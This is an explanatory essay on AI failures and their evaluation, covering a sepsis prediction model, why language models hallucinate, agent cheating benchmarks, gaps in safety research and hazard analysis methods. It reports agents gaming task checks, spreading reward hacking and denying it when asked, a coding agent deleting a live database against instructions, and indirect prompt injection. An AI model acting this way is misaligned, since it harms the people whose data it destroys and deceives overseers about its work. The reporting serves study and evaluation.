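Epic replaced the model in August 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of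 which had retrained it this way. They ran the old version in the background for comparison. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were in line with outsiders' results. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

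One weakness of the comparison is that a patient counted as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders, which would make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites, which suggests that any such effect was small.

So Epic was able to fix the first model's worst faults. Yet in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, while 95 had moved to the new one. Wong and colleagues do not explain why. The old version performed fairly well at one of their four sites, so some hospitals may have had little reason to switch quickly. Others may never have measured how well it performs on their patients.

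The new version still has other problems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied the higher setting could miss many patients. Most alerts are also still false, mainly because sepsis is rare. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at three hospitals near Boston without local training. Of every 1,000 stays, about 33 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 20 of those. It also flagged 12.4% of the other 967, or about 120, which is six false alerts for each true one. For half of its alerts to be correct, it would have to catch the same 20 cases while flagging only about 2% of the stays without sepsis. Wong and colleagues regard frequent false alarms as a known limitation of all sepsis models.

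Even the six-to-one ratio may be too favorable, because the usual method grades the model only once per patient. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. They then graded the same model hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. The results of hourly grading depend on the time window, and Wong and colleagues' locally trained models did better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

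### Why language models guess

A sepsis model returns a number even when the patient's record contains little information, and a language model can answer fluently about something it has no information on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how such answers arise and why they persist. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

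Their account follows the two stages of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text and becomes a *base model*. *Post-training* then adjusts the base model to make it, among other things, more useful and more truthful.

Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. They divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Then they imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell which are valid. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as valid if the model would produce it with a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that the model misjudges in this way ("iiv" is short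 for "is it valid") and $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of its own output that is false, then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between how often the model's output is above the probability threshold and how often the training text is. Ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

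The inequality comes from adding up two kinds of misjudgment. When the test accepts an error as valid, the model must give that error a probability above $1/|E|$, so it sometimes generates that error. When the test rejects true statements, the model has given them less probability than they have in the training text. If $\delta$ is small, the missing probability must have gone to other statements below the threshold. The valid statements among these can receive at most $|V|/|E|$ in total, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test has half the weight in the misjudgment rate. If a model misjudges 15% of the statements and the two correction terms are negligible, at least 30% of what it generates is false.

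Errors are unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model that has not seen the date can only guess among 365. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such gaps a model has using an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a correction that shrinks as the data grows, from 12 percentage points for a million training examples to about 1.5 for 100 million. A model is more likely to get a birthday wrong if it appears in only one obituary than if many texts mention it, as they do Einstein's.

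Other errors have causes that a better model can remove. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered two or three. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes spelling hard for them. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out step by step before answering and gets the correct count, which is one.

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring discourages this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Two imaginary models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. If one answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. If the other guesses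 on those 40 and gets 10 right, it scores 70 and ranks higher, despite giving 30 wrong answers.

As a remedy, they propose to state a confidence level $t$ in the instructions and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, with "I don't know" still worth zero. A model that is right with probability $q$ can then expect

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$, so guessing pays only above the stated confidence. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. The cautious model still scores 60, while the guesser drops to −20. At $t = 0$ the penalty disappears and the usual scoring returns.

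The researchers want this rule in the main benchmarks because they think separate tests for hallucination do little good while the tests that determine a model's ranking still reward guessing. Their calculation proves that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in finished products the incentive causes, or that developers would train differently under new rules. The decline in invented legal citations during 2026 suggests that rates can fall in practice, though court records cannot show whether scoring contributed.

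If the argument is right, hallucination persists partly because of a choice about what to reward, much as the choice of research topics affects which failures get attention. A provider can still penalise wrong answers in its own training, but it may rank lower on the benchmarks as a result.

### How far the errors can be avoided

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, not for all language models as some researchers have claimed. A program with a list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Their inequality implies that such a program must have a large $\delta$, meaning it no longer imitates the training text faithfully. Post-training can move a model away from faithful imitation in this way.

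The example is a counterexample to the claim of strict impossibility, but few people would want to use that program. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The practical question is therefore how many good answers people must give up to avoid the bad ones. In the imaginary exam, the cautious model gave up 10 correct answers to avoid 30 false ones. That is a very good trade for someone writing a medical record, but perhaps a poor one for someone who wants ideas and will check them anyway. The trade improves if a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and earlier studies found that the internal signals of language models contain some of that information.

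Abstaining from unreliable predictions keeps a model from misleading doctors, but it also leaves some patients without the model's help. Epic recommends disregarding its second sepsis model's scores during the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available, because they are unreliable without one. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases began within that hour and without a blood count.

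Comparing products is another way to test whether a failure is unavoidable. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat by satisfying the check on a task without properly doing the task. Like guessing in an exam, cheating raises an agent's score if the score depends only on passing. The test covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared, and deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with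 the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

This spread is good evidence that agents do not have to cheat in most runs of such tasks. It is weaker evidence that the developers with high rates could have matched the leaders without sacrificing anything else. The measure counts only cheating, so an agent that gave up at the first obstacle would also do well on it, and a model that seldom cheats may still invent facts. An average of 0.8% can also include frequent cheating in one scenario, since an agent that cheated in a fifth of that scenario's runs and never in the other 24 scenarios would get the same figure.

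In a contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, deliberate attacks on the safeguards of 24 models succeeded in 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts, depending on the model. More importantly, such rates may not hold in other settings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A company that deploys agents in teams, or on tasks unlike Gray Swan's, therefore cannot use the 0.8% rate to estimate expected harm.

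Deployers can themselves reduce cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, Kouremetis (2026) found that strict instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although they increased cheating in a few models.

Cheating rates also varied among Google's own models. In Gray Swan's runs, Gemini 4 Neon cheated 8.0% of the time, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Google may have learned how to reduce cheating only after it had trained the Flash model, or it may have already known how but given that model less attention because of its cost or intended use. Test scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

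## What safety research studies and what it leaves out

A developer who wants to reduce a failure usually starts from published research, which may describe the failure, provide a test for it and sometimes offer a remedy. If few people have studied the failure, the developer has to work all this out alone. Critics of AI safety research argue that researchers have neglected many failures of deployed products because they prefer problems they can study before release.

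### What companies and universities publish

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. To find those on safety and reliability, the researchers first kept papers with a word such as "risk", "bias" or "testing" in the title or abstract, which removed about half. An OpenAI language model then rejected most of the remaining papers, leaving 383 from companies and 795 from universities. A model assigned each of these 1,178 papers to one of eight categories.

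Company research was concentrated in two areas. *Alignment* means training a model to behave as people intend, and *testing and evaluation* means measuring what it can do and where it fails. Both happen mostly before release. The researchers used language models to estimate that only 15–35% of the testing papers dealt substantially with products in use. Only four papers in the collection were about moderation and filtering, the software around a model that blocks unsuitable answers.

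The researchers also searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for words related to high-stakes uses and risks. They credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) contained such words, as did 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%).

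| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

The 4% and 6% are not as small as they seem, because safety and reliability as a whole made up only 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. The search was also narrow. Its terms for medicine were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses.

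Universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but the two groups published almost the same number on false statements. A chatbot that makes things up is a worse product, so its provider has a commercial reason to study the problem. A finding that the chatbot is addictive could hurt sales or support a lawsuit, and none of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or the relationships that users form with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a philosophy concerned with human extinction, whose followers see the model itself as the source of danger and focus less on how people use it.

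A larger count gives little support to the second explanation. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. They counted 2,182 safety papers, whose share of the total rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were about controlling untrustworthy models, models that scheme or deceive, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Another 72% were about the inner workings of models, attacks on them, or alignment training. Worry about extinction may have drawn researchers to those subjects too, but papers directly about catastrophe were too few to have crowded out work on everyday harm.

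Silva and Oduro also recorded what evidence the papers used. Of the safety papers, 93.8% relied on automated scores, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. Only 11.3% of the safety papers' abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% for papers on AI ethics. This is partly because Silva and Oduro limited "safety" to work on highly capable systems and put most research on discrimination under ethics. They put research on the reliability of narrower systems, such as image classifiers, in a third category. But even ethics papers seldom used evidence from deployed systems (4.8%) or audits (4.9%).

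A broader definition of safety research changes both the number of papers counted and the subjects found to be neglected. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched leading conferences by keyword and found more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025 alone. The main topics were factual accuracy and misinformation, along with discrimination and hate speech, so it is hard to argue that researchers as a whole neglect hallucination. The clearest gap was in chatbots' effects on their users' thinking and mental health, such as addiction or the loss of skills through disuse. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers addressed these effects. *Brainrot* found much the same gap in the technical documents that companies published about seven families of models.

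### Who can see how people use the products

Researchers may study deployed systems so rarely because few can observe them in use. A provider that runs its own chatbot has records of conversations, complaints and internal tests. These records could supply the usage figures that incident lists lack. Legal duties to report incidents would fill only part of the gap, since they cover only failures.

Third parties produce most published evaluations of models after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 post-release sources that evaluated a model's effects on society. Third parties alone produced 211 of them, and providers alone produced 17.

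Outside researchers often test a model through its programming interface, which lets them send thousands of questions automatically. The public chatbot may behave differently because the provider adds instructions and filters that the interface lacks. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, notes that the public products are also personalised and keep changing. A good result through the interface may therefore reveal little about the advice a particular patient gets. The paper proposes that providers let independent teams test the real product at scale without penalty, under limits that protect privacy.

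Researchers can also get around the problem by asking users for their conversations. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a data company paid volunteers to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories and removed identifying details. This gives researchers real conversations, including some about health and money. However, people with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing to share them, and researchers cannot tell from shared histories how common a failure is among all users.

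Providers publish some information themselves. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a review of 13 providers by the non-profit Partnership on AI, which judged that the leaders had made significant progress in sharing usage information. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), however, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the use and impact of products were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly added companies, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that many of the most opaque areas have been opaque for three years.

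General usage statistics would not be enough. If a provider reveals that 5% of conversations concern health, outsiders still cannot tell how many of the answers were dangerous. Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access: limited samples for vetted academics, more for auditors bound to confidentiality, and a right for regulators to demand the rest. They would also protect companies from some legal liability for what they share, much as American law protects banks that report suspicious transactions. Without such protection, the records a company shares could be used as evidence in lawsuits against it.

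Privacy is also an obstacle, and it can affect developers as well as their critics. Raji and Dobbe describe a cancer project on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. They report that health privacy laws kept patient records from the project's AI system, IBM's Watson, which relied on medical guidelines and journal articles instead. Its advice was often too general to help doctors.

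### Agents that fail without an attacker

Public reports of failures are a poor substitute for usage records, but they can show what a benchmark leaves out. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) used them in *The Agent Incident Registry* to check a test of AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories, court records and the press. After merging duplicate reports, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation.

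Ninety-two of the records involve no attacker, and 87 of those events caused harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Another 110 records describe attacks or attempted attacks in actual use, and 92 of those caused harm. The remaining 285 describe weaknesses that people reported responsibly or that researchers demonstrated, and only five of these harmed anyone.

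The researchers compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark for *indirect prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. InjecAgent covers three of the registry's 12 agent settings, or "surfaces": office assistants, web browsers and coding tools. It combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases, all of which involve an attacker. An agent could pass every case and still delete a database during routine work. To test for that, a benchmark would need ordinary tasks in which, for example, the agent has more permissions than it should or has to recover from a fault.

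The figure of 92 overstates the gap. According to the registry's breakdown, only 38 of those failures involved a generative AI agent that took the harmful action itself. Most of the others involved physical machines that run on other kinds of AI, which nobody would expect InjecAgent to cover. InjecAgent was also built to study attacks, so other tests may cover what it omits. Gray Swan's cheating scenarios, for instance, include an agent that deletes another team's file with no attacker present.

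Kumar and colleagues warn that nobody can calculate failure rates from the registry, because it does not count the agents that ran without trouble and its contents depend on who publishes. A single research website supplied the largest group of records, and the registry seldom includes safeguards that worked. Real harm occurred in 38% of the records, but that share would fall if security researchers published more demonstrations, even if no agent became safer. For the same reason, nobody can judge how much testing failures without an attacker deserve from their number in the registry. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in showing that existing tests are inadequate.

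### The risks people name and the harms that happen

Another comparison of risks with incidents seems to suggest the opposite, that malicious people get too little attention. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, began with model cards, the descriptions developers publish alongside their models. They found 461,181 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template unfilled.

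A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the cards with real content and sorted them into seven categories. It did the same for 869 cases from the AI Incident Database. A collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks represented the views of researchers.

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions) and about technical weaknesses (37%). These accounted for 27% and 24% of the recorded incidents, so about half of the incidents were of kinds that developers often mentioned. Misinformation was nearly in balance, with 10% of mentions and 13% of incidents. The other four categories differed more:

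| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. This is compatible with the agent registry, because the two studies cover different kinds of attack. The malicious incidents in Rao and colleagues' data mostly involve people using AI against other people, such as a deepfake video that helped cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. That software worked as the swindler intended, whereas the attackers in InjecAgent turn someone else's agent against its user. The agent registry excludes deepfakes.

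The percentages are also a rough guide to what developers think. About 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, and the comparison counts every copy, so one paragraph from a popular model can count as much as thousands of separate judgments. Slow harms such as worse jobs rarely make the news, so few appear among the incidents. Rao and colleagues see researchers' interest in these harms as foresight. Because shares must add up to 100%, a wave of deepfake stories would lower discrimination's share of the incidents and make developers seem too worried about it, even if discriminatory systems did as much harm as before.

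### Would more research have prevented the harm?

Each known failure mode has already been described, so somebody knew it was possible. A shortage of research can still explain why it has no good test or remedy, or why nobody knows how common it is.

Counting papers may exaggerate that shortage. Strauss and colleagues did not count system cards, the documents in which companies describe the testing of a new model. They also report that Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep its findings from competitors. Companies also revise their models after attack tests and user complaints, but may not write a paper about the changes. This unpublished work protects the company's own customers, but other developers cannot learn from it.

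Sorting papers by subject also hides the value of general methods. One example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. OpenAI used it to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, which follows instructions. Papers on the method can affect the answers doctors and lawyers get from a chatbot, even if they never mention hospitals or courts. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, developers' main remedy for hallucination, having the model look up documents before it answers, is also general.

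A general method can also spread a fault widely. Strauss and colleagues cite research that found people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Training on such preferences can make a model flatter its users, a tendency called *sycophancy*. This may matter little when the subject is a poem but a great deal when a patient wants to stop taking a medicine, so someone still has to study particular uses.

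Research on a specific problem can lead to a quick repair. In one case in the agent registry, researchers showed that 11,908 login credentials still worked, and the affected companies replaced or cancelled them. The companies already had a cheap remedy and strong reasons to use it.

Other failures persist despite plenty of research. Silva and Oduro counted 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, more than on any other subject in AI ethics, yet discrimination and toxic content still made up over a quarter of the incidents that Rao and colleagues studied. The failure rate may still have dropped, since nobody knows how much use of these systems grew. But another paper would probably not have stopped the British police forces that knowingly went back to a biased face-search setting.

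Research could make more difference where no good test exists. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers favour failures they can spot in a single answer, because these are easier to label and score. Dependence on a chatbot develops over many conversations, and each answer may look fine on its own. They present this explanation as their own impression and mention other possible reasons, such as legal requirements and companies' influence on universities. A good test for dependence would help to distinguish between these explanations, because if developers had only lacked a way to measure the problem, some should improve their products soon after the test appeared. Chalkidis and Søgaard expect little from companies acting alone, because a provider has no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use its chatbot less. If they are right, the same incentive explains why the problem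 is neither studied nor fixed, and funding more studies would only address the lack of research.

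## Finding hazards before release: hazard analysis and testing tools

A study can describe a failure in general terms, but somebody has to notice that it could happen in a particular product and hurt particular people. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use hazard analysis to look for these dangers while the design is still easy to change. Teams that build machine-learning products rarely do this, and rely more on tests of the model and documents that describe it.

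### The four steps of STPA

STPA grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Its users start from the harm and work back to the design, and they treat people, training and rules as parts of the system, along with the software. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes four steps.

1. *Decide what to prevent.* The analysts list everyone with a stake in the system and what each of them values. A *loss* is an event that one of these people would want to avoid, such as a death or an unfair refusal of service. The analysts then look for hazards that could lead to each loss, for example two aircraft flying too close together. Turning a hazard around gives a *constraint*, a condition that prevents the hazard as long as it holds: aircraft must keep a minimum distance.
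2. *Draw the control structure.* A *controller* is anything that enforces a constraint, such as a pilot, an automatic alarm, a training course or a regulator. The drawing shows what each controller can do and what feedback it gets. If a constraint has no controller, the analysts look for one to add.
3. *Look for unsafe control actions.* An *unsafe control action* is something a controller does, or fails to do, that can lead to a hazard under certain conditions. For every action, the analysts ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short.
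4. *Ask why that would happen.* A *loss scenario* explains how an unsafe control action could come about. Pilots may misjudge distances, for instance, so the designers may add an automatic warning. The warning is a new controller that can fail in its own ways, so the analysts go through the steps again with the warning included.

An older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), starts from the parts. Engineers list what each part or step has to do, how it could fail, what would follow and what might cause it. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity $S$, for how often it is likely to occur, $O$, and for how hard it would be to detect, $D$. The product is the *risk priority number*, which tells them what to fix first:

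$$\mathrm{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) prints the detection scale in reverse, which would give priority to the failures that are easiest to catch. Even with the right scale, the product of the three scores can mislead. A failure scored 10, 1 and 5 gets 50 points, and so does one scored 2, 5 and 5, although the first might kill someone and the second would hardly matter.

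STPA produces no such ranking, but it is better suited to finding dangers that arise while every part is working. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies it, along with a second method, to a prototype robot with two arms that support patients who cannot hold the position for a breast X-ray by themselves. Staff cannot support these patients during the X-ray because of the radiation. Many of the hazards came from mistimed actions or from people misreading what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts. The team turned these hazards into requirements that make safety depend less on people's timing. For instance, the X-ray cannot start until the system has verified the patient's posture and the radiographer has approved.

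A component that learns from examples poses a further problem, because a fault may have entered long before anyone assembled the product. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted a method from the chemical industry in which experts apply "guide words" such as "no", "less" and "part of" to each element of a system. They applied it to an underwater vehicle that finds its own way to a dock. The word "no" led them to the case in which no data arrives from the camera and the vehicle takes an erratic path. An acoustic guidance system could serve as a backup. They also examined how people make the model and found other causes, such as wrong labels and missing data, which an engineer who examined only the finished vehicle could easily overlook.

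### A hiking-trail recommender

Hong and colleagues deliberately chose a product that seems harmless, modelled on an assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails. A user might ask for dog-friendly trails near a certain town. The language model then fetches information from a trail database and writes an answer. As far as the researchers knew, the only safeguards were the developers' instructions to the model and ChatGPT's built-in protections.

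The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, draft much of the analysis, with prompts that encouraged it to consider people affected only indirectly. The analysis listed 20 stakeholders, including hikers, the app's developers, organisations that manage trails, and local businesses. It identified 145 possible losses for these stakeholders and 1,159 hazards linked to those losses, about eight per loss. The model went through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. It then merged similar hazards under the researchers' supervision until 50 remained.

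One of the 50 is that the system recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". The researchers write that they would not have anticipated this without a systematic analysis. A mountain rescuer might have mentioned it right away, so the example supports asking outsiders as much as it supports using STPA.

Hong and colleagues list this hazard without designing a safeguard for it, but it is easy to continue from there. The loss is an injured hiker. The constraint is that the system must not recommend a trail in dangerous conditions, or must at least warn the user. Suppose the developers add a filter that looks up weather warnings and trail closures and removes dangerous trails before the model writes its answer. The filter is a controller, and removing a trail is its control action. That action could go wrong in every way on the checklist:

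- Missing: the weather service is down, so the filter receives no warnings and lets every trail through.
- Wrong: the filter checks the weather at the car park and misses the storm on the ridge.
- Badly timed: on Thursday a user asks about a hike on Sunday, and the filter checks Thursday's weather.
- Out of order: the model writes its answer before the filter has finished.
- Too long: a trail stays blocked for weeks after it has reopened, and the developers get so many complaints that they switch the filter off.
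- Too short: the filter clears a trail when the rain stops, although the river is still rising.

The next step is to ask how each of these could happen. For example, the weather service might change the format of its data, and the filter might treat a reply it cannot parse as "no warnings". The developers could make the filter warn the user when it gets such a reply. But if the service often fails, hikers will see the warning so often that they stop reading it. This is a new unsafe control action, so the analysis has to continue.

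Hong and colleagues did work through one safeguard, a dashboard for monitoring the system in use. They first assumed that an operator would look at it. Going through the checklist, they realised that the operator might not check it regularly, might miss a problem, or might stop paying attention after too many notifications. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for getting rid of false ones, and a person who checks in with the operator every month. They also considered that data scientists might trust a newer version of the language model too much and install it without testing how it works with the trail database.

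### Long lists and help from language models

Listing a hazard does not prevent it. Hong and colleagues listed 50 hazards but explored safeguards for only three: poor personalisation, the lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent to the use of their data. They did not explore safeguards against dangerous conditions, which were also on the list. They were illustrating a method and had no product to release, but a real team could also stop there, which would leave its hikers no safer from those conditions.

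Somebody therefore has to decide which hazards matter most, and a long list makes that harder. Reading 1,159 hazards at one a minute would take more than 19 hours. Merging them saves time but can hide differences. For example, the hazard about trails combines damage to nature with danger to hikers, and a filter that checks the weather could help hikers but would not protect nesting birds. The model also suggested 10 to 15 safeguards per hazard, which would mean at least 500 for the whole merged list. The researchers had to identify the ones that were impractical, costly or not effective enough.

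Ranking hazards by expected harm requires an estimate of how likely each one is, which may not exist for a new product. One researcher whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that you do not know whether a risk is "10% likely, 90% likely". A team can often judge severity before release, though, so it could start with the hazards that might kill or ruin somebody. This method is crude, but it would have ranked dangerous trails above poor personalisation.

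It is unclear whether a language model improves the analysis or only makes the list longer. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* is a position paper with a single example. The researchers did not have a second team analyse the same product without the model, and they did not measure whether using it reduced harm. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested a tool of this kind on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers, and report that it completed STPA tasks with high accuracy. If accuracy means agreement with those experts, though, the result does not show whether the tool would find hazards that the experts had missed.

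Such tools also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes language models citing nonexistent safety standards, much like the invented cases in legal briefs, and writing constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". The tools may also keep no record of which prompt produced which result, so a reviewer cannot trace a mistake to its source.

Controlled experiments on related tasks give mixed results. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 40 people in 20 matched pairs tried to find security weaknesses in computer systems. One member of each pair could use a language model.

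| Average per person | With a language model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Serious findings | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Less serious findings | 5.9 | 1.5 |

The people with a model found more than twice as many serious weaknesses as the unaided group. They also found about four times as many minor ones, so a smaller share of their findings was serious (61.4%, compared with 73.2% for the unaided group), and anyone acting on the results would have had more to sort through. The unaided group also found some serious weaknesses that everyone with a model missed.

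*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that help from a language model had a negative effect on requirements inspection. In the experiment, 34 computer engineering students in Florence checked a product's written requirements for faults such as wording too vague to test. The students were novices, and more experienced inspectors might have noticed when the model was wrong. The task could also matter. A security tester can often try out a suspected weakness, but someone who inspects requirements has to rely on judgment. Hazard analysis is closer to inspection, because nobody can find out before release whether a hiker will get caught in a storm.

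### Why few teams do hazard analysis

Even a cheap and reliable assistant would remove only some of the obstacles practitioners describe. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people who work on complex engineered systems and interviewed eight of them for half an hour each. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught software engineering for AI. All eight thought it important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal process that the company tracked.

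Interviewees often complained about the time hazard analysis takes. One had developed a new method and tried it at a company, which appreciated the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. Because teams keep changing their software, an analysis may be out of date as soon as they finish it. The paperwork was also tedious because teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets and had to update them by hand. One company knew of specialised software but would not pay for it.

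Training was another obstacle. Some small firms employed only data scientists and expected them to build the whole product, though these employees might have no experience with large software systems. Much of the thinking about hazards then covered only the model. One team usually left its designer out of discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", even though a designer may know best how people will misunderstand a screen or ignore a warning.

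Interviewees also reported that some organisations had discouraged people from looking for hazards, because a record of them could make the organisation liable. In such cases, not knowing about a danger and having no incentive to fix it are not separate explanations, because the organisation had an incentive not to know. Fear of liability may also have affected the study. Two of the eight interviewees asked to see the questions in advance so that they could get approval to answer, and some of the 29 people who gave no interview may have had similar worries.

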